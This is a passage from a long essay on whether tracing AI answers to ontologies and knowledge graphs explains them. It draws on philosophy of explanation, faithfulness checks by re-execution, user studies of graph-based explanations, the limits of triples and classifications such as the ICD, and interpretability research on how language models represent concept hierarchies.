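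A derivation from an ontology looks much like an explanation in Hempel and Oppenheim's model, with axioms in place of laws and triples in place of conditions. However, many axioms describe how people classify things. "Every documentary is a film" is true because of what the words mean, and no observation could test it, so Hempel and Oppenheim would probably not have counted it as a law.

A well-known objection, usually credited to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, concerns a flagpole and its shadow. When the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a shadow of about 11.9 metres. If *h* is the height, *s* the length of the shadow and θ the angle of the sun, then

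s = h / tan θ and h = s × tan θ

The first equation lets us derive the shadow's length from the flagpole's height, and this explains why the shadow is 11.9 metres long. The second lets us derive the flagpole's height from the shadow's length, but nobody thinks the shadow explains why the pole is 10 metres tall. Both derivations meet Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, so those conditions can't be enough for an explanation.

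Ontologies often produce derivations that give good reason to believe a conclusion without explaining why it is true, just as the length of a shadow lets us calculate a flagpole's height but doesn't explain it. In the film graph, the reasoner derives that Ines Varga is a person from the fact that she directed a film, but directing the film didn't make her a person. A medical ontology might similarly derive that a patient has influenza from a positive test, although the infection caused the test result.

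### Causes and contrasts

Causal accounts solve the flagpole problem by requiring an explanation to cite causes. In the philosopher James Woodward's version, one thing explains another if changing the first would change the second. Shortening the pole would shorten its shadow, but shortening the shadow with a lamp would not change the pole.

Under this account, whether a trace counts as an explanation depends on the question. If a database computes an answer, deleting a fact that the query needed changes the result, so the trace causally explains why the system returned that answer. It doesn't explain why the answer is true, because deleting "Amoxicillin is an antibiotic" from the ontology would change the system's answer but not the drug's effect on patients.

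An ontology can explain facts causally if it stores causal relations. Besnard, Cordier and Moinard (2010), in *Ontology-based inference for causal explanation*, start from the statement that fire causes smoke and infer that fire explains smoke. They note that the inference from cause to explanation is often less direct, and they make it by combining causal statements with a hierarchy of classes. Still, a trace only shows that someone recorded a causal claim. A standard reasoner treats a relation named "causes" like any other relation, and can't distinguish a claim based on a clinical trial from one based on two things that often occur together.

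Contrastive accounts of explanation are based on the observation that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. A patient with strep throat may ask why the doctor prescribed amoxicillin rather than oseltamivir. A triple stating that amoxicillin treats strep throat is only half the answer, because the system also needs a reason against oseltamivir. The drug ontology has none, since under the open-world assumption oseltamivir might treat strep throat too. If the ontology's owner added the axiom "only antibiotics treat strep throat", the reasoner could rule out oseltamivir.

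The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who developed a contrastive account of explanation, thought that context also determines which facts are relevant. He described a tower whose owner chose its height so that its shadow would reach a particular terrace. Here the shadow helps explain the tower's height. A causal theorist can reply that the owner's wish for the shadow explains it instead. On either view, the person who designs the explanation has to know what the user is asking, and they can't learn that from the derivation alone.

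### The Explanation Ontology

*Explanation Ontology*, by Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, turns distinctions like these into an OWL ontology for people who design AI systems. The ontology links an explanation to the user's question, the system's recommendation, and the data and methods behind that recommendation. It defines 15 types of explanation and gives conditions for each, so a reasoner can infer which types a system's records support.

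In one example, a reasoner classifies the explanations for a food recommender's suggestions. It classifies an explanation for eating spiced cauliflower soup as contextual if the explanation depends on the season, and it classifies an explanation that gives facts in favour of creamed broccoli soup and facts against tomato soup as contrastive.

The table applies the conditions for some of the types to a traced answer:

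| Type | Typical question | When a trace supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace-based | What steps led to this recommendation? | When the recorded steps produced the answer |
| Data | How did the system use its data in this decision? | Partly: it identifies the facts used, but not the model's training data |
| Contrastive | Why this option rather than that one? | When a second trace shows what counts against the alternative |
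| Counterfactual | What if this input were different? | When the system can run again with a changed fact |
| Scientific | Which studies support this? | When the stored facts link to studies |
| Statistical | What percentage of patients recovered? | When the graph stores the figures |

Traces contribute little to most of the other types of explanation, which include comparisons with past cases, simulations, explanations of why a decision is fair, and explanations of who is responsible for it.

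A trace-based explanation requires a record of the steps the system used to reach the recommendation. A database query with provenance meets this condition, as does a rule engine like the one Das built for clinical explanations, but a triple that software attaches to a finished answer does not. The reasoner can't enforce the condition because it relies on the designer's description. If the designer labels an attached triple as a system trace, the reasoner will classify the explanation as trace-based.

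Chari and colleagues also note that domain experts often already know the background facts behind an answer and don't always value seeing them. A doctor who asks why a system recommended amoxicillin is unlikely to be satisfied with "amoxicillin is an antibiotic". Chari and colleagues evaluated the ontology on whether it could answer designers' questions and represent five applications, so their work doesn't show which types of explanation help users make better decisions.

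### Does explaining an answer require an ontology?

Arguably, every explanation depends on an ontology, even an unwritten one. Someone who says "Antibiotics don't treat influenza" assumes that antibiotics, diseases and treatment exist. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) describes the philosopher and computer scientist Nicola Guarino's view that using a language commits a speaker to a way of dividing up the world, even if the speaker doesn't realise it. On his definition, an ontology makes part of that commitment explicit. *Arguments using ontological and causal knowledge* (2014) strictly separates causes, ontologies and explanations, but calls ontology key to producing sensible explanations from causal statements.

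Making these commitments explicit helps readers check claims. In the claim that paracetamol treats influenza, "treats" could mean "cures the infection" or "relieves the fever". If an ontology has a separate relation for each meaning, the system has to specify one, so the reader knows which claim to check. But the argument shows only that an explanation needs some set of concepts, not that a language model used the concepts in a particular ontology or that a derivation from them explains its output.

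The opposing view is that only an account of the model's own processing can explain why it produced an answer. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) distinguish mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's inner workings, from local explainability, which explains individual outputs. They warn that a model's written reasoning may not be faithful to how it reached its answer. The same concern applies to a trace, since the model may never have used the statements in it.

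This argument is convincing when the model writes the answer, but less so when a database computes it. The system then includes the database, so an account of the model's processing would explain the query but leave out the facts that determined the result. A full account of the model's calculations would also be far too long for anyone to use, and it wouldn't show whether amoxicillin treats influenza. The two sides are mostly answering different questions, since studying the model's processing helps explain why the system gave an answer and the ontology helps people judge whether to believe it.

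### Four tests

Developers could hold an explanation to at least four standards. Each rules out some bad explanations and lets others through:

| Test | What passing shows | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Derivability | The answer follows from the ontology | A remembered answer with statements attached later |
| Re-execution | The recorded steps are enough to reach the answer | Steps the model wrote after settling on the answer |
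| Causal dependence | Changing the evidence changes the answer | A wrong answer based on a misread fact |
| Improved judgement | People accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones | An unfaithful explanation that happens to be useful |

Two frameworks from 2026 check explanations by re-executing them. In one of them, *TRUE* (Yang, 2026), a model writes its reasoning as a sequence of operations, without intermediate values or the final answer. A separate program, which never sees the original question, then carries out the operations. Yang calls the explanation trustworthy if the program reaches the correct answer.

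The main experiment used GPT-4o-mini on 200 questions from each of six benchmarks, with four styles of prompt. For answers that were originally correct, it measured how often the program also reached the correct answer from the steps alone. The average was 98.1% for school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and 95.4% for harder mathematics (MATH), but only 38.5% for HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts about the world. Yang attributes the low figure to facts missing from the steps. A graph could supply them, so re-execution should suit graph traces.

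The style of prompt could also make answers much harder to check with little change in accuracy. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard), two prompts produced accuracies of 71.5% and 70.0%, but the program could reproduce 95.8% of the correct answers with the first prompt and only 45.7% with the second.

Yang treats these scores as a measure of faithfulness, but they show only that the steps are sufficient to reach the answer. A model that remembers an answer can still write steps that lead to it. The definition also counts an accurate record of a mistake as unfaithful, because re-executing it gives the wrong answer, even though a developer looking for the cause of an error would want that record. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini also interpreted the steps for the checking program, so a misunderstanding that affected both the writing and the checking could go unnoticed.

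Anantharangachar (2026), in *Theorem-Grounded Execution Ontologies for Interpretable Machine Reasoning*, builds the steps from an ontology. The system assigns a problem to a branch of theory, such as group theory, and loads an ontology of objects, states and operators for it. Each operator has preconditions, and it adds some properties to the current state and removes others:

new state = (old state − removed properties) ∪ added properties

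The resulting graph of states is the explanation. A replay succeeds if the same operators produce the same changes and reach the same goal.

The reported results conflict. On problems derived from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, one table gives a replay success rate of 42.4%, while another gives 100% for the full system. In the first set of results, the system also reached its goal on every problem but made a valid change of state on only 42.4% of them, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own definitions. Removing the check on semantic conditions changed none of the three measures in the component tests. The framework is a clear proposal for what a replayable explanation could contain, but these figures don't establish how often it works.

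Replay also can't detect a bad rule. If the ontology contained the rule "all antivirals treat strep throat", the system would derive that oseltamivir treats strep throat, and every replay would reproduce the error.

### Do traces improve people's judgement?

*The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (Li, Appleby and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to graph tracing. The researchers' tool, LinkQ, has a language model write a SPARQL query and displays the query, a diagram of its structure, the items it refers to, and the results. Fourteen people with experience of knowledge graphs and language models used LinkQ while thinking aloud. The researchers deliberately included questions that LinkQ tended to get wrong, and warned participants that it made mistakes.

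Participants often trusted wrong answers. When LinkQ gave *Gladiator* as the winner of the Oscar for best picture in 2023, one participant recalled that the film was old and suggested that its sequel might have won. When LinkQ wrongly returned no vulnerabilities for Google Chrome, another reasoned that Chrome was probably well maintained. Participants who knew knowledge graphs well inspected the queries but tended to believe any answer whose query looked reasonable. Those who didn't know them well almost never looked at the queries before running them. Seven of the 14 participants followed links to sources, and four accepted answers without checking.

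The participants' favourite feature was a diagram of what the system was doing at each moment. Li and colleagues think this diagram probably contributed most to the excess trust. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether people would have caught more errors without the diagram.

In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment with 204 participants to compare a model's reasoning shown as text or as an interactive graph. Each node in the graph held a short statement, often in the form subject, relation, object. Each participant saw one format and worked on either verbal or visual puzzles. For each of 15 questions, participants gave an answer, saw the model's reasoning, and could then change their answer. The reasoning supported a wrong answer on five of the questions.

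| Effect of graph compared with text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Following the model's wrong answers | −14.4 points | No clear difference |
| Rejecting the model's correct answers | No clear difference | +18.6 points |
| Correcting the model's errors | +12.7 points | −23.3 points |
| Satisfaction rating | −0.76 | +0.74 |

The graph helped with verbal puzzles only when they were hard, and it made people worse at judging the answers to visual puzzles. In both cases people were more satisfied with the format that helped them less, so satisfaction ratings are a poor way to choose an explanation. The verbal result suggests that showing how statements depend on each other can help people find errors. It doesn't show that tracing an answer to a knowledge graph would have the same effect, because these graphs came from a language model's arguments and didn't link to stored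 facts.

*Reasoning Consensus* (2026) found that a graph saved people time and effort but didn't make them more accurate. Eighteen students identified the main reason for an answer, and the point where rival answers diverged, about as accurately from a graph (82%) as from raw reasoning (82%) or a debate between models (79%). They took a median of 3.4 minutes per question with the graph, 5.1 with raw reasoning and 4.4 with the debate. On a five-point scale, they rated the effort at a median of 2.5 for the graph, 4 for raw reasoning and 3 for the debate.

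Links to evidence can also make people more cautious without changing what they do. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 NASA researchers and engineers edited two model-written drafts about Mars exploration. They used ordinary source citations for one draft and a more detailed interface for the other. The detailed interface split the model's answers into claims, matched each claim to evidence in four papers, and marked unsupported claims and omissions. Participants trusted the model less with the detailed interface (3.68 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.22). But they kept about as much of the draft either way, with similarity scores of 0.75 and 0.73, where 1 means no edits. The study didn't measure whether the edits removed errors, so it can't show whether the added caution was useful.

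The kind of evidence people see seems to affect how well they check answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked people to check AI-generated answers against documents. They did about as well with a tool that retrieved relevant passages as with the full document, and worked faster. They were also fast with a model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer, but they relied on the AI too much and were less accurate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment with similar results. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. These findings are a reason to show users the stored fact and its source passage, and to be wary of adding a model's explanation.

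References don't help users who don't look at them, however they are designed. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform it tested. Rates were highest on ChatGPT, where users hovered about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time.

### When checkable reasons are enough

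A defender of traces can accept all this and reply that, in an audit, reasons that someone can check may matter more than the process that produced them. An appeal court reviews a judge's written reasons, not the judge's private thoughts, and mathematicians accept a valid proof however its author found it. Some of the law supports this view. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe the "right to explanation" associated with the EU's data protection regulation as requiring an AI system to justify its specific decisions.

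This is a good reply when the auditor checks every answer before anyone acts on it, can confirm the premises independently, and finds that they are enough to establish the answer. For example, the trader's return of 6.9 is right if the prices, quantity and rule are right, whether or not a model also produced it from memory.

The reply is weaker when the premises are true but incomplete. "Amoxicillin treats strep throat" is a checkable reason for a prescription, but the patient may be allergic to penicillin. An auditor who reads only the trace would approve the prescription. To catch the error, they would have to check the patient's record for reasons against it.

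Showing that the graph supports an answer is also not enough when an auditor checks a sample and draws conclusions about the rest. Suppose the auditor examines 200 of 10,000 answers and finds that the graph supports them all. If database queries produced the answers, correcting a fact in the graph will correct every later answer that depends on it. If the model answered from memory, it may keep giving the old answer. To predict which will happen, the auditor needs to know what the answers depend on, and the 200 traces don't show that.

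Rules that leave room for choice cause the most serious problem. Suppose a bank may refuse a loan to anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income, but doesn't have to. Two applicants have debts equal to 45% of their income, and the system approves one and refuses the other. The trace for the refusal cites a true figure and a real rule, so it passes every check. The system may still have refused the applicant because of their ethnicity and cited the debt afterwards. To find out, an auditor would have to compare decisions across many applicants, or change the applicant's ethnicity in the input and see whether the decision changes.

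## What a fixed set of concepts leaves out

The trace for the refused loan could be entirely true and still omit the reason for the refusal. A trace can also omit part of the answer itself, because an ontology can express only what its concepts and logic allow. This limit remains even when software maps every sentence correctly.

### One sentence, one triple

Suppose a model summarises a trial of a heart drug by saying, "The drug probably helps older patients unless their kidneys are failing." The nearest triple is "the drug, treats, heart failure", which leaves out the uncertainty, the age group, the exception and the trial behind the claim. If the graph contains this triple, a patient with failing kidneys would see a complete trace supporting the drug, even though the original sentence doesn't say it would help them.

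Richer formalisms can restore each of these, at a cost:

| What the triple drops | What can express it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A statement about the statement, like the references in Wikidata | More triples, and longer queries |
| Age group | A class of patients above a stated age | Someone has to replace "older" with a number |
| Exception | A rule that holds by default | New facts can cancel old conclusions |
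| Probability | A probabilistic logic | It needs numbers that the sentence doesn't give |

The usual way to store such a claim is to create an item that stands for the whole of it:

```
:claim1  :drug        :DrugA ;
         :treats      :HeartFailure ;
         :group       :PatientOver65 ;
         :exception   :KidneyFailure ;
         :likelihood  "probable" ;
         :source      :Trial12 .
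```

The extra item is needed because splitting a claim directly into pairs can lose information. If one trial supports a low dose for older patients and another supports a high dose for younger ones, the four pairs "drug, older", "drug, younger", "drug, low dose" and "drug, high dose" no longer show which dose goes with which group. *HyperRAG* (2026) argues that any straightforward split into two-way relations loses the original combinations, each item's role, or how many times the items occurred together. It proposes using a hypergraph instead, in which one link can join any number of items.

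A reasoner doesn't automatically apply a stored exception. A query for drugs that treat heart failure will return Drug A for every patient unless the query includes a check for kidney function.

OWL can do better by defining a class of older patients without kidney failure and stating that the drug helps all of them. But the reasoner then needs proof that a patient's kidneys work. Under OWL's open-world assumption, a missing test isn't proof, so the reasoner can't conclude that the drug helps an untested patient. A default rule solves this by assuming that the kidneys work until there is evidence that they don't. With this rule, a new test result can cancel an earlier conclusion, which never happens in OWL, so someone has to recheck saved traces. The rule also leads the system to recommend the drug to patients with undiagnosed kidney failure.

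"Probably" is harder because it is ambiguous. It could mean that the drug helps 80% of older patients, or that the researchers are 80% sure it helps older patients in general. More trials could remove the researchers' doubt but not the variation among patients. In a probabilistic logic, the author has to pick one reading and a number. The logic then has to combine that number with everything else known about the patient, and ten yes-or-no facts already have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Designers usually cope by assuming that many of the facts are independent, which may be false.

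Different kinds of negation are also hard to represent with a fixed set of concepts. "The drug doesn't help" might mean that it has no effect, that it does harm, or that nobody has shown a benefit. *Three Types of Negation of Triple and its Elements* (2026) argues that plain triples can't distinguish different forms of negation because the logic behind them has only one form, and it proposes an extended triple.

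Adding concepts and relations to a graph eventually stops being worth the effort. *LinearRAG* (2025) gives the example "Rachel reluctantly agreed to go running with Phoebe", which no single triple captures. One could add a relation for reluctance, but the next sentence might need yet another relation. *LinearRAG* drops explicit relations, uses the names in a text to connect passages, and leaves the language model to interpret the original wording. This keeps the nuance, but a reasoner can't derive anything without explicit relations.

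### Who chose the categories

However expressive the logic is, someone has to choose the concepts. Doctors agree that in a stroke, a blocked or burst blood vessel damages the brain. But the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) classifies stroke as a circulatory disease in its tenth edition and as a disease of the nervous system in its eleventh. "Stroke is a disease of the nervous system" therefore has a one-step trace in ICD-11. A reasoner using ICD-10, with its chapters treated as disjoint classes, would refute the same claim with an equally valid trace.

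In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap separated questions asked inside a linguistic framework from questions about the framework itself. "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" is an internal question, and the rules of arithmetic settle it. "Do numbers really exist?" is an external question, and Carnap thought it made sense only as a practical question about whether it is useful to talk this way. On this view, a trace can show where ICD-11 puts stroke, but not whether we should classify strokes that way.

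W. V. Quine denied that anyone could cleanly separate statements that are true by the rules of a language from statements that are true because of facts, a distinction Carnap needed. He thought choosing a framework was continuous with choosing a scientific theory, so evidence bears on both. The stroke case seems to favour Quine. Neurologists argued for reclassifying stroke on the ground that it injures the brain, which is both a fact about strokes and a reason to prefer one classification. But Carnap's distinction still helps someone reading a trace, because the axiom at the end may record a decision without the reasons for it.

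Some decisions about which categories a medical classification includes have little to do with medicine. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied the history of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). They report that an early list had about 200 categories because that was how many lines fitted on an Austrian census form, and that the classification described causes of death common in rich countries in more detail than those common elsewhere. A death that fits no specific category still gets a code, so anyone who traces a statistic to that code will find a valid entry.

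Money can also affect how people use the categories. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024) had four medical coding experts compare 3,372 sets of codes from hospital records with the ICD-9 hierarchy. The experts were troubled by how often catch-all codes such as "other and unspecified anemias" appeared. Sometimes the hospital can't know more, but good coding often means going back to the doctor for details, partly because insurers are more likely to pay a specific claim. A model trained on these records could learn to use "unspecified" where a better code exists, and its answers would still all trace to real ICD entries. The WHO made the codes more specific in ICD-10, but this helps only if people use them.

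### Statements with no place in the ontology

In early January 2020, a doctor in Wuhan could have correctly said that a patient had a new coronavirus disease, but no disease ontology had a class for it. A reasoner couldn't test the claim because nobody could write it in the ontology's vocabulary. The nearest class might be viral pneumonia. Tracing the claim to that class would support the true statement that the patient had viral pneumonia, but would leave out the important fact that a new coronavirus had caused it.

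A new kind of disease, crime or financial product may need new classes, relations and rules, and somebody has to decide how they fit with the old ones. By contrast, when a name fails to link because the graph lacks a Chilean town, the graph needs only one more item, which the existing relations can describe.

*EMERGE* (Zaporojets, Daza and colleagues, 2025) measured how well software keeps a knowledge graph current. It matched 233,000 Wikipedia passages with 1.19 million Wikidata edits around seven yearly snapshots from 2019 to 2025. Given a passage about Adam Peters joining the Washington Commanders, for example, the software must create an item for Peters, link it to the team, infer that he is human, and mark his old job with the San Francisco 49ers as out of date.

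Language models were much better at getting the gist of an update than at writing the edit. For new facts about existing items, GPT-5.1 working without the graph scored 77.3 out of 100 on a loose measure of similarity to the correct triples and 39.9 on a stricter one. When it had to produce the exact identifiers, using material retrieved from the graph, it found only 12.7% of the new facts and 12.5% of the outdated ones. Giving it the right items and relations raised the first figure to 39.4%, and giving it the right outdated triples raised the second to 37.6%. Models have improved a lot since GPT-5.1, so current scores are probably higher, but the gap shows that a model can understand a passage and still not know how a particular graph would record it.

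Unusual events made the task harder. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Wikidata editors used relations that are rare elsewhere in the graph, such as "significant event", "target" and "has cause". These rare relations made up about 40% of the triples involving new items in that year's snapshot. On the loose measure, they scored 8.0 points lower when the passage named both items and 17.8 points lower when the software had to infer the link.

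*EMERGE* still understates the problem of missing concepts, because every correct answer in it is an edit that someone managed to express in Wikidata. Statements that fitted no relation never entered the test. The growth of Wikidata's vocabulary is better evidence of the problem. The 2019 snapshot had 5,646 types of relation, and the 2025 snapshot had 12,304. Many of the additions only link items to their entries in outside catalogues, so the number of new concepts is probably much smaller than the number of new relation types. But a statement that was impossible to trace in 2019 may well be traceable now, so whether a statement is traceable depends on the edition of the graph.

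### Does the model use the same concepts?

A trace describes an answer in the ontology's terms. If a language model's internal concepts had the same structure as the ontology, those terms might also describe how the model reached the answer. Researchers have found that the two structures overlap considerably but do not fully match.

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied chains such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia. They learned a linear map from a model's internal state at the lower term to its state at the higher one, and tested it on parts of the hierarchy held back from training. They then asked how often they could read the correct parent from the internal state, and how often pushing that state towards a different parent changed the model's prediction. For plants and animals, the results were:

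| Model | Parent read correctly | Prediction changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 35% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80% | 12% |

In Qwen3 14B, the information was present in the model's internal state, but changing it had little effect on the prediction. The model may use some other part of its state to make the prediction, or the linear map may have missed the part that matters. Either way, being able to read "bird" from a model's state at "owl" doesn't show that the model relied on it.

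In one test, the researchers changed only a place's direct parent and checked whether the levels above it changed too. After they pushed the Israeli city of Tiberias towards Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B also favoured Northern Africa over Western Asia and Africa over Asia, as an ontology would require. But across all the places where every level should have changed, the direct parent changed 30% of the time, the region 56% and the continent 63%. A reasoner that derived the continent from the country would never change the continent without changing the country. These figures suggest that the models often arrive at the continent without deriving it from the country, and Sakata and colleagues don't claim that the models contain a complete symbolic tree.

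Part of the overlap may come simply from the way people write. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words close together in WordNet, a graph of English word meanings, tend to appear near each other in text. They model the strength of this association as falling with the number of links *d* between two words:

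association = α × e^(−β × d)

For a small tree of organisms, they fitted α = 1.967 and β = 1.235. This gives 0.17 for "bird" and "fish", which are two links apart through "animal", and 0.014 for "bird" and "tree", which are four links apart. They proved that word representations learned from such a pattern separate the broadest branches first, such as plants from animals, then finer ones, such as birds from fish. Representations from word2vec, a simple method, and from Gemma 2B both showed this structure. A match with WordNet therefore doesn't show that a model has a special mechanism for "is a kind of", or that it applies the rule as a reasoner would.

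Other comparisons have found mismatches, particularly within categories. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models' groupings agreed with people's well above chance, but for most models the correlation with people's judgments of how typical each item was fell below 0.2. Most people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, but a standard ontology can't express this because an item either belongs to a class or doesn't. So a trace leaves out both the gradations that people use and the different ones in the model. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) reports that when researchers asked for examples of everyday categories in Italian, the models' answers overlapped with people's by less than 25%.

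Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, ideally one for each concept. *AlignSAE* (2025) found that an ordinary autoencoder scattered each of six ontology relations over hundreds or thousands of features, and that extra training could gather each relation into one place. This makes the relation easier for a developer to work with, but because the extra training produced the match, it is little evidence of how the model was organised before. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) found that in image models, a specific feature such as "tennis racket" often suppressed the general feature "tennis". An ontology requires the opposite, because everything in the narrower class also belongs to the broader one.

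An explanation can also start from the model's own concepts instead of an ontology. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) finds the words that best fit a model's internal state at each layer, then changes words in the prompt to see which concepts support which. In one case, a prompt used "river" to make clear which sort of bank it meant, and the resulting map of concepts showed the model shifting from river words to financial ones before it gave the wrong answer. A language model that judged the explanations gave them an average faithfulness score of 0.71, compared with 0.59 for the best alternative. The four models tested were tiny (at most about a billion parameters), and a judge's opinion is weaker evidence than an intervention. The method is also limited to a fixed set of concepts, the words in the model's vocabulary.

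If changing a concept inside the model changed its answers in the way the ontology predicts, the ontology's terms would fairly summarise that part of the model's behaviour, and a user could rely on them to predict answers to new questions. If the answers didn't change that way, the trace could still support the original answer, but a reader who sees "dolphins are cetaceans, and cetaceans are mammals" might expect the model to treat dolphins as mammals everywhere, when it may have reached this one answer by some other route.

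### The price of imposing structure

Structure can also make the answers worse. da Cruz, Tavares and Belo (2025), in *Ontology Learning and Knowledge Graph Construction*, asked 20 questions about a grant application from their own company, Granter.ai, and compared several ways of supplying the evidence:

| Evidence given to the model | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Graph with an ontology learned from text | 3 |
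| Graph with an ontology learned from a database | 4 |
| Passages found by ordinary text search | 12 |
| Either ontology graph with the source text attached | 18 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG | 18 |

Putting the original text back, with no other change, raised the number of correct answers from 3 or 4 to 18 out of 20. That is a large gain, but the test used only one document, and the graphs had lost information through extraction errors as well as through their limited concepts. Graphs can also do worse than plain text search, which costs much less. *Beyond Explicit Edges* (2026) found this for several graph systems, including GraphRAG, on short, independent questions.

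Requiring structured output can itself make some models less accurate. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models to answer in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The six open-weight models all lost accuracy on average, while three newer closed models lost none when they were only asked for a format. Most of the loss came from asking for the format (3.9 points on average) rather than from software that blocked invalid tokens (1.6 points).

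*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found nearly the reverse. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, but enforcing it lowered accuracy by 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B. The results probably differ because the models differ, so a developer has to test the model they plan to use. None of these formats is an ontology. With an ontology, the model must also choose the right class and relation, so it can make more kinds of mistakes.

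Accuracy falls most when the output format leaves no room for reasoning before the answer. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on hard mathematics fell to 10% when the interface forced it to submit its answer as a function call, because it wrote no reasoning beforehand. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models can give wrong answers that still fit the required schema.

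Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model reason freely and then convert the result into triples. This is a problem for tracing because the triples now come after the answer, so they can't be the reasoning that produced it. A developer may have to choose between a model that reasons in the ontology's terms and one that gets more answers right.

### Living with the gaps

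A missing concept can be added, and language models can help. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), a model judging which concepts were necessary scored an F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.68 for the human benchmark. When the annotators reviewed the 16 cases where the model disagreed with their agreed labels, they found oversights of their own, though they could see the model's reasons, which may have swayed them. The model also judged only concepts that had already been proposed, and nobody had proposed the one the doctor in Wuhan needed.

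Aligning several ontologies gives the reader more than one point of view, but merging them can fail outright. Take the two editions of the ICD, with circulatory and nervous diseases as disjoint classes:

- Stroke ⊑ CirculatoryDisease (ICD-10)
- Stroke ⊑ NervousDisease (ICD-11)
- CirculatoryDisease ⊓ NervousDisease ⊑ ⊥

The symbol ⊑ means "is a subclass of", ⊓ means "and", and ⊥ is the empty class. Together, these axioms entail that nobody can have a stroke. Dropping the third axiom fixes the contradiction but removes one way for the reasoner to catch errors. It seems better to keep the classifications separate and state which one each trace uses.

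A developer can also derive an ontology from data, which reduced false alarms in the UniProt study. Class hierarchies remain difficult to derive. *OntoLearner* (2026) reports low recall on the Gene Ontology, which has 62,046 classes. In a materials-science ontology, true parent–child pairs had embedding similarities from 0.60 to 0.97, while some unrelated pairs scored above 0.8, so no cut-off could separate them. A derived ontology also reproduces any recording habits in the data, so one learned from the hospital records would probably make "unspecified" a prominent concept.

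The remaining option is to admit the gap. A system could keep the original sentence next to its triples and list what they omit: "supported: the drug treats heart failure; not represented: older patients, kidney failure, probability". It could also distinguish a claim that the graph doesn't contain, which calls for a search, from one that the ontology can't express, which calls for a new concept. This takes little work, and I can't see a good reason for a system not to do it.

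If developers judge a model by the share of its statements that trace to the graph, the easiest way to improve the score is to have the model produce statements that fit the graph. "The drug treats heart failure" traces perfectly, but a doctor needs the sentence about older patients with working kidneys, which doesn't trace.
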